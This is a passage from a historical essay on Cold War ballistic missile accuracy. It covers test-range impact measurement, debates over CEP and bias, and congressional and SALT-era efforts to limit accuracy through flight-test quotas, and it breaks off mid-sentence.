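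At Eniwetok, another atoll in the Marshall Islands, observers on towers used cameras and surveying instruments to locate impacts to within about 30 metres, but only by day and in good weather. In 1965 the Air Force added radars that could detect the column of water thrown up by an impact if it was at least 8 metres high and lasted three seconds. Engineers checked the system by dropping oil drums full of sand from an aircraft. The radars could locate an impact to within about 3 metres but time it only to within a second and a half. Minuteman II and III needed timing at least fifteen times better, so engineers put three hydrophones in the lagoon at Kwajalein.

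Test ranges had to locate impacts more precisely as missiles improved, because errors in locating the impact make a missile look less accurate than it is. These errors combine with the missile's own by the square-root rule. A random location error of 90 metres makes no visible difference to the measured accuracy of a Polaris A-1 with a CEP of 3,700 metres, but it would make a missile with a CEP of 100 metres appear to have one of about 135.

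### One live warhead

In May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live nuclear warhead towards an area of ocean near Christmas Island, and the warhead exploded. This test, code-named Frigate Bird, is the only one in which the United States has fired an operational long-range missile with a live warhead all the way to its target area. The following year, a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

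Frigate Bird showed that the whole sequence from launch to explosion could work, but it was very weak evidence of how often it would. A missile that failed four times out of five would still have a one-in-five chance of passing a single test. One impact also could not reveal much about the CEP, which depends on how widely many impacts scatter.

Officers used to bombers found the evidence from missile tests too limited. Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, explained the difficulty from the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. Its planners could take reliability figures for aircraft from hundreds of thousands of sorties but had nothing comparable for missiles. Even if 25 missiles fly and about three-quarters succeed, the typical uncertainty in that success rate is about nine percentage points.

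Senator Barry Goldwater made the dispute public while running for president in 1964, arguing that the country's missiles were less dependable than the government claimed. His doubts helped the case for bombers, which he favoured, so they are easy to dismiss. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from an academic reading group, accuses many critics of missiles of abusing science for political ends.

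But official assurances deserved some suspicion. The New York Review of Books quotes a memoir by Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official who attended a Pentagon meeting about Minuteman II in January 1967. The programme's director, Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank, had heard when he took the job that it was the best programme in the Air Force. At the meeting he admitted that about 40 per cent of the new missiles were out of action, and further questioning established that their guidance systems had failed. The episode shows that the people running a programme could be badly misinformed about it, but it does not prove Goldwater right about the missiles of 1964, because Minuteman II entered service after his campaign.

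The CEP covers only missiles that work, so a missile that cannot leave its silo does not affect it. The CEP also leaves out how well the warhead performs. After 1963 the United States could explode warheads only underground, separately from the missiles that would carry them. Bunn and Tsipis report that the first three tests of the warhead for the Mark 12A re-entry vehicle produced much less energy than predicted, and that the designers had to modify the warhead before a fourth test succeeded.

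### The polar route

By 1980 critics had turned to bias, the constant offset between the target and the average point of impact. American missiles flew west from California in tests, and Soviet missiles flew east across Siberia. In a war both would fly north, over the Arctic. In November 1980 the critics argued in The New York Review of Books that missiles on this route might land as close together as their CEPs indicated, but around a point away from the target.

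The physicist Richard Garwin said that engineers fired a missile, saw how far it had missed, and adjusted the guidance system until later shots landed on target. But whenever they fired a new model or used a slightly different range, he said, the bias (the consistent part of the miss) changed, and nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand. They would have no practice shots to learn from on the polar route.

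Gravity was one possible cause of error. If the real pull of gravity differs from the missile's mathematical model by one part in 100,000 throughout a five-minute burn, the missile's velocity will be wrong by about three centimetres a second, enough to move the impact by roughly a hundred metres. Accelerometers do not sense gravity, so the missile does not correct for the difference. Missiles launched from neighbouring silos would share the error. The critics were right that gravity could cause an error, but they wrongly thought the guidance system would register an unexpected pull as upward motion and steer off course.

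The critics also cited an estimate that a jet stream blowing at 180 knots would push a warhead 325 metres off target. The estimate assumed a drag coefficient of 0.4, which seems better suited to a blunt warhead than to the slender ones of the time, so 325 metres is probably too high. But a wind over a missile field would push every warhead arriving there in the same direction.

Schlesinger's secret testimony to senators in March 1974, later declassified, was their best evidence. He said that flights from the California range were not much help in determining how accurate missiles would be against the Soviet Union, and that with any loss of accuracy in real operations, American counterforce capability "goes to the dogs very quickly".

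Colonel Alan MacLaren replied for the Pentagon that engineers could not neglect gravity and the atmosphere, but that these were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". Satellites had measured the earth's gravity field, including its variations over the Arctic. The earth's rotation affects a northbound missile differently from a westbound one, but engineers can calculate that effect.

American missiles had also flown in more than one direction. Stumpf records Minuteman flights from Florida to the South Atlantic, near Ascension Island, and from California to several parts of the Pacific. If a single error model could account for the impacts on all these routes, engineers had some reason to trust it on another. Garwin claimed that the bias changed unpredictably from range to range, which would mean that no single model could fit them all. Settling the dispute required the test records,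 which were secret.

The size of the bias matters too. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a bias of less than about 100 metres would make very little difference to an attack on a silo built to withstand 2,000 psi. The table extends their calculation to larger biases, using the lethal radius given earlier, scaled for the MX's smaller warhead, and assuming that every missile works.

| Bias (metres) | Chance that one SS-19 warhead destroys the silo (CEP 250 metres) | Chance that one MX warhead destroys the silo (CEP 100 metres) |
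|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 98% |
| 100 | 59% | 92% |
| 200 | 49% | 63% |
| 300 | 35% | 21% |

With a bias of 300 metres, the MX does worse than the much less accurate SS-19. The MX's warheads land close together in the wrong place, while the SS-19's scatter widely enough that some hit the target. As engineers reduced the CEP, an attack depended more on the bias being small.

The critics established that nobody had measured the bias on the routes missiles would fly in a war, and that the usual calculations of silo vulnerability assumed it was zero. But they did not show that the bias was large, so they had no good grounds for concluding that missiles could not reliably hit silos. The guidance engineers could name the likely causes of bias and had methods for estimating most of them, but they could not prove from flights over other routes that they had found every cause.

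Americans knew even less about Soviet missiles, whose accuracy they had to infer from intercepted telemetry, radar tracking and satellite photographs. By 1985 the Central Intelligence Agency put the CEP of the SS-19 at 435 yards (about 400 metres), while the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at 325 yards (about 300 metres). With two warheads aimed at each silo and no breakdowns or bias, an attack would destroy about 55 per cent of the Minuteman force by the CIA's figure and 76 per cent by the DIA's. The 110-yard disagreement therefore changed the estimated loss by about 210 of the thousand American missiles. Bunn and Tsipis had used a CEP of 250 metres in 1983, which gives a loss of 86 per cent.

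### The certainty trough

MacKenzie found that people's confidence in accuracy figures depended on how close they were to the work behind them and whether they were committed to the missiles. The engineers who produced the figures knew how many assumptions went into them. Confidence was highest among people one step removed, who were committed to the missiles and received the CEP as a finished number. People who were hostile to the missiles, or whose careers lay with bombers, were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips at the committed users, between the engineers and the critics.

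The graph explains why a programme office might be more confident than the laboratory that supplied its numbers. In its post, the reading group objects that the graph combines two different things, how close people are to the research and which side they are on. Garwin, for example, knew the technology well and also opposed the policies that depended on it, so either could explain his doubts. Schlesinger also fits the theory poorly. He was pressing for more accurate missiles in the same year that he told senators nobody could know how accurate they would be in a war. He may have been reassuring them that his policy was not preparation for a first strike, since he used the uncertainty to argue that neither side could launch one with confidence.

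People used the same doubts to argue for bombers, for cancelling the MX, for radio guidance and for larger warheads, according to a list by MacKenzie that Loukissas (2006) quotes in *Reading Response*.

MacKenzie accepted that people cannot shape the material world however they like. A warhead that splashes down five kilometres from its target does so whatever anyone believes. To calculate a CEP from the splashes, however, people have to agree on which flights count, whether to include bias, and whether results from a calm lagoon apply to Siberia. Loukissas worries that if technical facts are bound up with politics like this, MacKenzie's own claims may be as baseless as those of the engineers he studied. But a CEP can depend on people's choices and still have a basis, because someone with access to the flight records and the error model can challenge each choice, much as the critics tried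 to do from outside.

### Knowledge and confidence

Engineers use flight tests to learn a missile's errors so that they can estimate and improve its accuracy. Tests also make people more confident that the weapon will work, including the officers who would fire it and the government it threatens. Soviet ships waited in the Pacific to collect the telemetry from American tests.

A single test can provide much more knowledge about a missile than confidence in it, or the reverse. Engineers learned almost nothing about the CEP of Polaris from Frigate Bird, but a nuclear explosion at the end of a missile's flight persuades people that the missile works. If the telemetry is good, engineers may learn a great deal from a missile that fails two minutes after launch, even though its owners trust it less. Computer simulation can supply some of the knowledge without a launch, but as MacKenzie pointed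 out, whether it can also supply confidence depends on how valid people believe the simulation to be.

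## Attempts to limit accuracy by law and treaty, 1969 to 1979

In 1969 Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, told a Senate committee that guidance accuracy was a laboratory development and nobody could stop it. Ruina favoured arms control, and MacKenzie uses his testimony to show that even people who wanted to restrain the arms race assumed that missiles would become more accurate.

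Ruina had a point that limits on guidance work would be hard to verify. American satellites could count Soviet silos and American radars could track Soviet test flights, but neither could detect a better gyroscope in a Moscow laboratory. However, the American government cancelled both SABRE and Poseidon's star tracker before the year ended, which weakens the 1969 claim that such work was unstoppable.

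Deborah Shapley, a reporter for the journal *Science*, gave a better-informed version of Ruina's view in 1978, in articles titled "Technology Creep and the Arms Race". She argued that accuracy improved through many refinements, each too small to force a president or a negotiator to decide whether the country wanted more accurate missiles. Her version leaves more room for choice than his, because an official who noticed the refinements could refuse to pay for them.

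The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. The agreements of May 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit accuracy. If accuracy could not be limited, it made sense to limit things that satellites and radars could detect.

That August, Philip Odeen sent a paper on counterforce to his boss, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. It survives in the White House's *Brooke Letter* (1972), a file of memos and draft replies to a senator. Odeen's staff saw "a large measure of inevitability" in both sides acquiring counterforce weapons, on the American side because of small gains in accuracy. They thought SALT could only postpone the day when ICBMs became vulnerable, or phase them out on both sides. They also doubted that the two countries could find a negotiable,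 verifiable and acceptable limit on missile quality. The staff reasoned from the same premise as Ruina's testimony, a belief that can be partly self-fulfilling, though nothing in the paper connects the two.

### The campaign to stop MIRV tests

The first large effort was to restrict MIRVs, which made accuracy much more dangerous to silos. In the summer of 1969, 113 members of the House of Representatives sponsored resolutions calling for a mutual freeze on testing and deploying them. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs heard 15 witnesses and published its conclusions in *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969).

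The case for a freeze depended on timing. Each side could watch the other's test flights from a distance, but satellite photographs could not show whether a silo held one warhead or a dozen. Once one country had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume that it was deploying them. The subcommittee called this the "point of no return" and found no firm evidence that either side had reached it. The Pentagon expected to finish its development tests in June 1970, which left less than a year to agree on a freeze.

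Opponents doubted that a freeze would hold. Some witnesses suggested that the Soviet Union could conceal MIRV tests by releasing only one warhead, launching from deep inside its own territory, or hiding the warheads in clouds of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The subcommittee concluded that a ban would need extra rules about how each side conducted its launches. Most witnesses also wanted the ban to cover older multiple warheads, which all fell on a single target, because the two kinds looked alike in tests.

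American officials disagreed about whether they could detect cheating on a test ban. A Pentagon memo released by the National Security Archive reports that the intelligence agencies thought they could probably verify a ban without inspectors, but that "many people in this building doubt that conclusion". When the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed a moratorium, the military chiefs objected. Wheeler argued in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that the Soviets would suspect a trick if they thought the United States had already proved its MIRVs. He also recalled that the Soviet Union had abandoned an earlier moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961.

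The subcommittee urged the administration to seek a MIRV freeze in SALT but advised against passing a resolution. The Senate nevertheless voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for a resolution by Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, that asked Nixon to propose a mutual suspension of tests and deployment.

In the talks that spring, the American delegation offered to ban both the testing and the deployment of MIRVs, but only with inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. That would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing, while the United States had no way to check what Soviet factories produced. According to another document from the National Security Archive, the president's outside advisers on arms control suggested adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal. Their studies indicated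 that the United States could adequately monitor the combined ban.

Nixon did not pursue it. The Air Force put its first Minuteman IIIs into silos in June 1970, on about the schedule it had given Congress a year earlier, so the campaign does not seem to have slowed MIRVs. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the outcome Nixon's and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake".

### What Nixon promised

Brooke had more success in limiting accuracy itself, at least on paper. In October 1969 Congress released testimony in which General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, described a programme to increase warhead yield and reduce the CEP to make "a hard target killer". Brooke and another Republican senator, Jacob Javits, wrote to ask whether this was American policy.

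On 19 December David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force to postpone serious consideration of a higher-yield re-entry vehicle, or of any other means of destroying hard targets with ICBMs, until the outcome of SALT was clear. He did not want to risk undermining the talks. Ten days later Nixon assured Brooke that the United States had no current programme to develop a MIRV for hard targets.

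These assurances left considerable room for improving accuracy. Nixon added that methods developed to get warheads past Soviet defences might also improve accuracy, which he called a "straightforward fact about technology". Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force, wrote to Senator Javits in January 1970 that part of what Ryan had described was "normal evolutionary improvements in accuracy and reliability". If the improvements were normal and evolutionary, the Air Force could continue them without breaking the president's promise. Shapley later called this process creep.

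For a while the administration limited counterforce weapons more than its critics could have forced it to. In October 1971 Senator James Buckley of New York proposed extra money to give Minuteman III and Poseidon better warheads for counterforce. The Pentagon opposed him, arguing that such weapons might give the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, remarked that the department did not often oppose an amendment giving it more money. His committee had also restricted a research programme on re-entry vehicles to yields and accuracies too low for attacking silos.

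The restraint weakened as soon as SALT produced an agreement. In the summer of 1972 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Congress for an extra $20 million for improved re-entry vehicles, without telling the White House. Officials offered several reasons for the request, including the need to attack buried command posts, but Odeen told Kissinger that the main purpose was to destroy silos.

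Odeen's figures also show that accuracy mattered more than yield. The Pentagon wanted to increase the yield of each Minuteman III warhead from 170 kilotons to about 500 and reduce the missile's CEP from about 300 metres to 140. The staff estimated what a thousand improved missiles, nearly twice as many as the Air Force ever deployed, could do to a Soviet force of 1,600 ICBMs. Better guidance with the existing warheads would leave 115 Soviet silos intact, and adding the larger warheads would reduce that to 35. Yet Odeen questioned the larger warhead and treated the gains in accuracy as already under way.

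Brooke read about the plans in *The New York Times* and wrote to Nixon again on 7 August. Brooke was about to give the keynote speech at the Republican convention, so the White House sent him only an interim reply. One memo to Kissinger recommended that the eventual answer be "fuzzed up enough to deprive him of an issue". An early draft for Laird promised no programmes that were superfluous or provocative "and, in particular, none of a first strike character". Kennedy sent the Pentagon the final text on 30 August, after the convention (*Senator Brooke's Letter*, 1972). That version kept the promise about superfluous and provocative programmes but left out the words about a first strike.

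### McIntyre loses the vote

Congress blocked efforts to improve the accuracy of ICBMs and submarine missiles in the budgets for 1972 and 1973, according to *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, an official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In September 1972 the Senate also passed a resolution against seeking a first-strike advantage by developing counterforce weapons.

The leading opponent was Thomas McIntyre, a Democrat from New Hampshire who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on research. In early 1974 Schlesinger asked for $77 million to give Minuteman III better guidance and the larger Mark 12A warhead, and to study a warhead that could manoeuvre as it fell. McIntyre accused the administration of breaking its promise. Walter LaBerge, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, replied that better guidance would not make a pre-emptive strike possible without a much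 larger force. That is hard to reconcile with Odeen's figures, which assumed a thousand missiles, the number of Minutemen already in silos, though fewer than half of those were Minuteman IIIs.

McIntyre and Brooke proposed an amendment to withhold the money unless the president certified that SALT had failed to control MIRVs. On 10 June 1974 the Senate debated the improvements for more than two hours in a rare closed session, then rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 37. Stennis, who had helped to restrain the Pentagon three years earlier, spoke against McIntyre because the Soviet Union had been building up its forces.

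This vote is evidence against both Ruina and Shapley. Senators knew what the guidance money was for, discussed its effect on silos in detail, and voted to spend it. If seven of the 49 had voted the other way, the work would have stopped, at least for a time.

A year later Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an amendment to remove the funds for 50 Minuteman III missiles intended for operational flight tests. It lost by 56 votes to 27, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 207* (1975).

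The new warhead was delayed once more when Donald Rumsfeld, who succeeded Schlesinger, put off production by a year. He presented this to Congress as restraint during SALT but admitted privately that he wanted to avoid another bitter debate before the 1976 election. The House Appropriations Committee pressed for production anyway, President Ford agreed, and Rumsfeld ordered it to begin in December 1976. By the end of the decade the Air Force had put the Mark 12A on 300 of its 550 Minuteman IIIs and roughly doubled the missile's accuracy.

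The campaign did cause some delay, though probably not much. The longest delay on record was to the warhead, which entered production seven years after Packard's order. Congress was not the only cause, since Packard acted to protect SALT and the warhead's early tests gave disappointing yields. For guidance, the clearest delay was the two years between Laird's request and the 1974 vote. Engineers were already refining Minuteman III in those years, and nobody can say how accurate it would have become with full funding from the start.

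### Six test firings a year

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, made the most ambitious proposal. Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 on the outline of a second treaty, SALT II, which would allow each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Carter thought these ceilings were far too high.

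In late March, Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took two proposals to Moscow. The modest one was to sign what the two sides had agreed at Vladivostok and postpone their disputes about cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Carter much preferred the other, which he outlined to reporters on 30 March (Carter 1977, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*). It included a limit of six test firings a year for intercontinental missiles and a limit on tests of medium-range missiles.

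Vance had described the package to the Soviet ambassador nine days earlier. Dobrynin (1977), in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, records that Vance linked the limit on tests to a freeze on new types of ICBM. The limit of six flights a year was far below the usual number for a new ICBM, so it would have slowed the development of any new missile and given engineers less data for reducing errors.

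The table compares the main 1977 terms with those of the treaty that the two countries signed two years later. The first two figures for heavy missiles and launchers in the 1977 column are the provisional ones that Vance gave Dobrynin.

| Subject | American proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and bombers on each side | about 2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
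| Soviet heavy missiles | about 150, down from 308 | 308 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | about 550 | 820 |
| New types of ICBM | none | one for each side |
| Mobile ICBMs | none | none until the end of 1981 |
| Test firings | six a year | no limit, but advance notice of many launches |
| Concealment | an end to it | no encryption of test data that impedes verification |

### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet leaders rejected both proposals. Carter told reporters that the Soviets had given no specific reasons. He guessed that they needed more time to consider the larger proposal because it was such a radical departure.

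Dobrynin's record suggests that explanation is too kind. He had told Vance on 21 March that neither proposal offered a real basis for agreement, that the larger one was even worse than the smaller, and that the Americans were plainly seeking a one-sided advantage. He asked what the Soviet Union would get in return. Vance offered to give up the MX, which he described as a heavy mobile missile with increased accuracy, if the Soviet Union halved its force of heavy missiles. The MX was still in development, whereas the Soviet Union would give up about 150 missiles that it was already deploying or had planned. Vance argued that the cuts would affect both sides, since the United States had 2,150 launchers and bombers, but conceded that the reduction in the total would affect the Soviet Union more.

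Dobrynin also objected to starting again, telling Vance that the Soviet Union negotiated with the government of the United States and that agreements would mean little if each new administration reconsidered what the last one had settled. The complaint came up again in Moscow, where the Soviet side regarded Carter's plan as contrary to the Vladivostok accord, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). Vance told reporters that Brezhnev had called the plan one-sided and unfair (Carter and Vance, 1977, *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*).

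The Soviets had the same grievance about the smaller proposal. They believed that the Vladivostok agreement had limited cruise missiles carried by aircraft, because the text referred to air-launched missiles. The Americans insisted that it meant only ballistic ones. Postponing the subject would have left the United States free to build weapons that the Soviets thought it had already agreed to restrict.

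Dobrynin's record contains no objection to the limit on test firings. Soviet leaders may still have disliked it, since a freeze would have preserved the American lead in guidance. But the limit was one clause in a package that they refused for other reasons, and the Americans did not propose it separately. Slocombe (2025), who led the Pentagon's SALT task force, writes in *President Carter's Admirable Arms Control Legacy* that Carter had approved a fallback position for Moscow and then decided against letting Vance use it. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a quota on tests as part of a deal it considered fair.

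### What SALT II kept

Negotiations resumed in May, and Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty left out the quota on test firings and weakened the freeze on new missiles, allowing each country to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM.

The treaty defined a new type of missile by features that the other side could observe. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the load it could carry) differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an existing missile. The definition did not include guidance, so the Air Force could fit an old Minuteman with entirely new instruments and software and it would not count as a new type.

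The United States could use its one exception to SALT II's limit on new types for the MX. The limit did not apply to submarine missiles of ordinary size, such as Trident II. SALT II therefore allowed both of the missiles that later reached an accuracy of about a hundred metres, and Carter supported both programmes.

The rule on test data was similarly narrow. It banned a side from encrypting its telemetry only when that prevented the other from checking compliance. Telemetry showing a missile's launch weight had to stay readable because the treaty limited launch weight. The treaty did not limit accuracy, so each side could presumably still encrypt the measurements that showed how well its guidance worked.

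Vance had acknowledged this gap in November 1977, when he told senators that the restrictions then under discussion could slow Soviet progress towards threatening the Minuteman force. He could not promise that they would prevent the threat if the Soviet Union was determined to improve its missiles' accuracy, and he thought that even tighter controls might fail (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978).

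The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any chance that the Senate would approve the treaty soon. Both governments nonetheless said they would observe it, and the United States did until 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. By then the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of encrypting test data and of testing a second new missile, the SS-25. The Soviet government replied that the SS-25 was only a modernised version of an older missile.

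## How limits on flight tests were meant to freeze accuracy

SALT II did not regulate missile guidance, but supporters of test limits thought a treaty could still restrict accuracy indirectly. A country with the right satellites can observe flight tests, and engineers needed those tests to turn a better gyroscope into a more accurate missile.

### Why engineers needed flights

The arms-control analyst Lora Lumpe describes the American test sequence in her chapter of *Space Power Interests* (edited by Hayes, 1996). New parts fly first on old boosters, as components for Trident II did on Minuteman. A new design then makes 20 to 30 development flights from a launch pad, in good weather. Another 30 or 40 flights under more realistic conditions give war planners their estimates of reliability and accuracy. After that, test flights continue each year, with about six a year for an ICBM.

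Flight testing takes a lot of missiles. *The MX Missile Test Program* (Dombey, 1986), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that the Air Force planned to buy 193 MX missiles, deploy 50 and set aside the other 143 for testing.

Flight tests kept exposing faults that work on the ground had missed. Lumpe cites Robert Sherman, who argued for a test ban in *Arms Control Today* in 1987. Sherman reported that six of eight new American and Soviet missiles first flown in the 1980s failed on their first flight. He also reported that the MX's guidance performed brilliantly in early tests but became less accurate once the production team took over from the development team. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Raining Warheads* reported three recent failures in Trident II tests.

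A former Soviet rocket engineer described another case. Technicians had successfully fired one missile's engines at every ten-degree step from 40°C to −40°C except −30°C. In the winter of 1965–66, the Soviet rocket forces took one of these missiles out of service, gave it a dummy warhead and tried to launch it. It exploded on the pad because its fuel lines oscillated violently in a narrow range of temperatures around −30°C. Factories had already built thousands of these missiles.

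Errors in accuracy can stay hidden in the same way. An error that engineers have not thought of will be missing from their error model, and only a comparison with a real flight will reveal it. Farooq Hussain, a sceptic of test bans, accepted in 1981 that only flights could resolve some problems with confidence, including trajectory bias, re-entry and the manoeuvring of MIRVs.

Commanders also wanted evidence before they relied on a missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff required 90 per cent confidence that a missile's true reliability was no more than ten percentage points below its success rate in tests. Dombey calculated that if about nine flights in ten succeeded, the Air Force would need at least 36 flights, with no more than four failures, to meet this standard. It planned only 24 for the MX, relying partly on its experience with earlier missiles. The Joint Chiefs' guidelines did not cover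 accuracy.

Finally, long-range launches are easy to detect because rocket exhaust is hot. Wright (2017), in *Why Freezing North Korea's Weapons Programs Would Make Us Safer*, points out that American infrared satellites detected even the short-range Scuds that Iraq fired at Israel in 1991. A limit on flights would therefore restrict tests that engineers could not easily skip and that a rival could count.

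### What six flights a year can prove

In 1977, Carter proposed a quota of six flight tests a year. In 1985, Sidney Drell, a physicist, and Theodore Ralston calculated that halving flight tests from an average of twelve a year to six would greatly delay confidence in improvements to accuracy.

Suppose a missile has no bias, each flight is independent, and engineers know only where the warheads land. By the formula given earlier, the relative uncertainty in a CEP estimated from *n* flights is about 1/(2√*n*), which is about 20 per cent for six flights and 10 per cent for 25.

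Now suppose that engineers install a better accelerometer, and will accept that it works only if the measured CEP falls by at least twice the uncertainty. Twice the uncertainty is 1/√*n*, so to confirm an improvement of a fraction *d* they need

*n* = 1/*d*²

| Improvement in CEP | Flights needed | Years at twelve flights a year | Years at six flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (say, 200 to 100 metres) | 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
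| 20% (200 to 160 metres) | 25 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10% (200 to 180 metres) | 100 | 8.3 | 16.7 |

The table assumes that engineers know the old CEP exactly. If they had measured it with only 25 flights, the uncertainty in the old figure would be too large for any number of new flights to confirm a 20 per cent improvement. Even if they knew the old CEP exactly, a real improvement of 20 per cent would have only about an even chance of passing the test after 25 new flights.

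A quota on test flights would make small refinements in accuracy very hard to confirm, though it would hardly delay a breakthrough that halved the error. At six flights a year, confirming a 10 per cent improvement would take longer than the 15 years the Air Force expected to keep the MX. Shapley had argued that accuracy advanced through refinements too small for politicians to notice. Under a quota, engineers would have been unable to measure many of these refinements from where the warheads landed.

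However, engineers also use telemetry, which may let them identify a faulty accelerometer from a single good flight. Finding the same fault from impact points alone would take years. The four-year figure therefore overstates the delay for a well-instrumented programme. A treaty that aimed to freeze accuracy might have restricted telemetry, but the START I treaty of 1991 required each side to broadcast it and share the recordings. Wilkes, van Frank and Hayes (1991), in *Chasing Gravity's Rainbow*, complained that sharing the data might even help both countries improve their missiles faster.

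Missiles with several warheads weaken a quota too. One MX test in March 1989 delivered seven dummy warheads to two target areas at Kwajalein. Warheads from one missile share its guidance errors, so they do not count as separate shots, but they are worth more than one. If *m* warheads fly on a missile and a fraction *ρ* of their squared error is common to all of them, they provide about as much information on the CEP as this many independent shots:

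*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*²)

If a missile carries ten warheads and half of the squared error is common to all of them, each flight gives about as much information as three independent shots. Six flights a year would then provide the equivalent of about 18 shots, and engineers could confirm a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy in 16 months instead of four years. An effective quota would have had to limit the number of warheads on each test as well as the number of launches.

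But a national quota has to cover every type of missile. Dombey calculated that the MX alone would need about six flights a year to meet the Joint Chiefs' guidelines, even after its initial tests were over. Lumpe puts American launches in the early 1990s at 20 to 30 a year, apparently including submarine missiles. With only six flights a year, a government would have had to choose between checking its old missiles and improving its new ones.

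### From Brezhnev's offer to a complete ban

Most proposals of the early 1980s were for limits on new missiles rather than on test flights. On 23 February 1981 Brezhnev offered to limit the deployment of new missile submarines, and said the Soviet Union could agree to ban new ballistic missiles for them and the modernisation of existing ones. The ban would have stopped Trident II, which first flew in 1987. But it did not cover land-based missiles, which carried most Soviet warheads.

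Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted the offer to a Senate subcommittee in April 1983. The federation's *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) prints his testimony. Stone proposed a "Ballistic Missile Holiday", in which neither superpower would build new types of ICBM or submarine missile. He argued that if the United States deployed Trident II, the Soviet Union would match it within a few years. Soviet submarines could then attack American silos and bomber bases at the same time, with ten minutes' warning. The United States had introduced MIRVs and then found its own silos threatened by Soviet MIRVs, and Stone expected the same to happen with accurate submarine missiles.

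The holiday would have stopped Trident II but would not necessarily have frozen accuracy. The Air Force had recently made Minuteman III much more accurate, largely by changing its software, and a ban on new types would have allowed such changes. Brezhnev's ban on modernisation went further for submarine missiles, but it is hard to see how anyone could have checked a missile's software. Limits on flights would have partly addressed this problem. The Federation had separately suggested that both sides hold back ICBM flight tests while they negotiated.

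Support for banning flight tests grew later in the decade. The nuclear freeze movement had demanded a complete ban in 1982. In 1987 a group of congressional Democrats proposed an American-Soviet ban that would let the United States first finish testing Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile. Les Aspin and five of the six Democrats then running for president backed the proposal.

MacKenzie concluded in his 1987 chapter "Missile Accuracy" that even a partial ban on flight tests might be enough to stop further gains in accuracy. The arithmetic best supports this conclusion for the plateau Hepfer described, where hundreds of small errors remained. Further progress would have to come from many slight improvements, which are the hardest to confirm with a limited number of tests.

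At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan proposed that both superpowers eliminate their ballistic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists supported him in a letter, which it published in *Arms Race Unfrozen at Iceland?* (1986). Six years later, its *Revisiting Zero Ballistic Missiles* (1992) set out a draft treaty for every country to sign. The United States and Russia would destroy half their missiles by an agreed year, and each signatory would give up its remaining missiles when the countries that threatened it did the same. All of them could keep nuclear bombers. The draft did not limit flight tests directly. Stone expected tests to expose cheating, since a country would need quite a few visible flights before its missiles could threaten bombers on their bases.

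Lumpe, who worked with Stone at the Federation, argued for a ban on all flight tests, mainly to prevent more countries from acquiring long-range missiles. She thought an annual quota would do little to stop them, because most of those countries flew only a few tests a year.

| Proposal | What it would have stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, 1981 | New submarine missiles and modernisation of existing ones | Land-based missiles |
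| Ballistic Missile Holiday, 1983 | New types of ICBM and submarine missile | Better guidance in existing missiles |
| Drell and Ralston, 1985 | Half of flight tests | Large improvements, and any that telemetry could confirm |
| Draft elimination treaty, 1992 | Half of American and Russian missiles, and eventually all missiles | Tests of the remaining missiles in the meantime |
| Lumpe, 1996 | All flight tests | Laboratory work and space launches |

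No government adopted any of these proposals. In 1987, however, the superpowers accepted a flight-test ban for one class of weapon when they agreed to eliminate land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban lasted more than thirty years but ended quickly once one side wanted to test again. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and, according to Courthouse News, soon flew a cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

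### Telling a space launch from a missile test

In the early 1960s Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, considered proposing a flight-test ban to the Soviet Union. Officials studied about a dozen possible restrictions, and NASA rejected them all because they might interfere with its launches.

NASA had reason to worry, because the same rocket can launch a satellite or a warhead. In March 1993 Russia flew a converted SS-25 missile as a space launcher. A country could also use space launches as cover for improving its missiles.

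Sherman proposed separate rules for each part of the flight:

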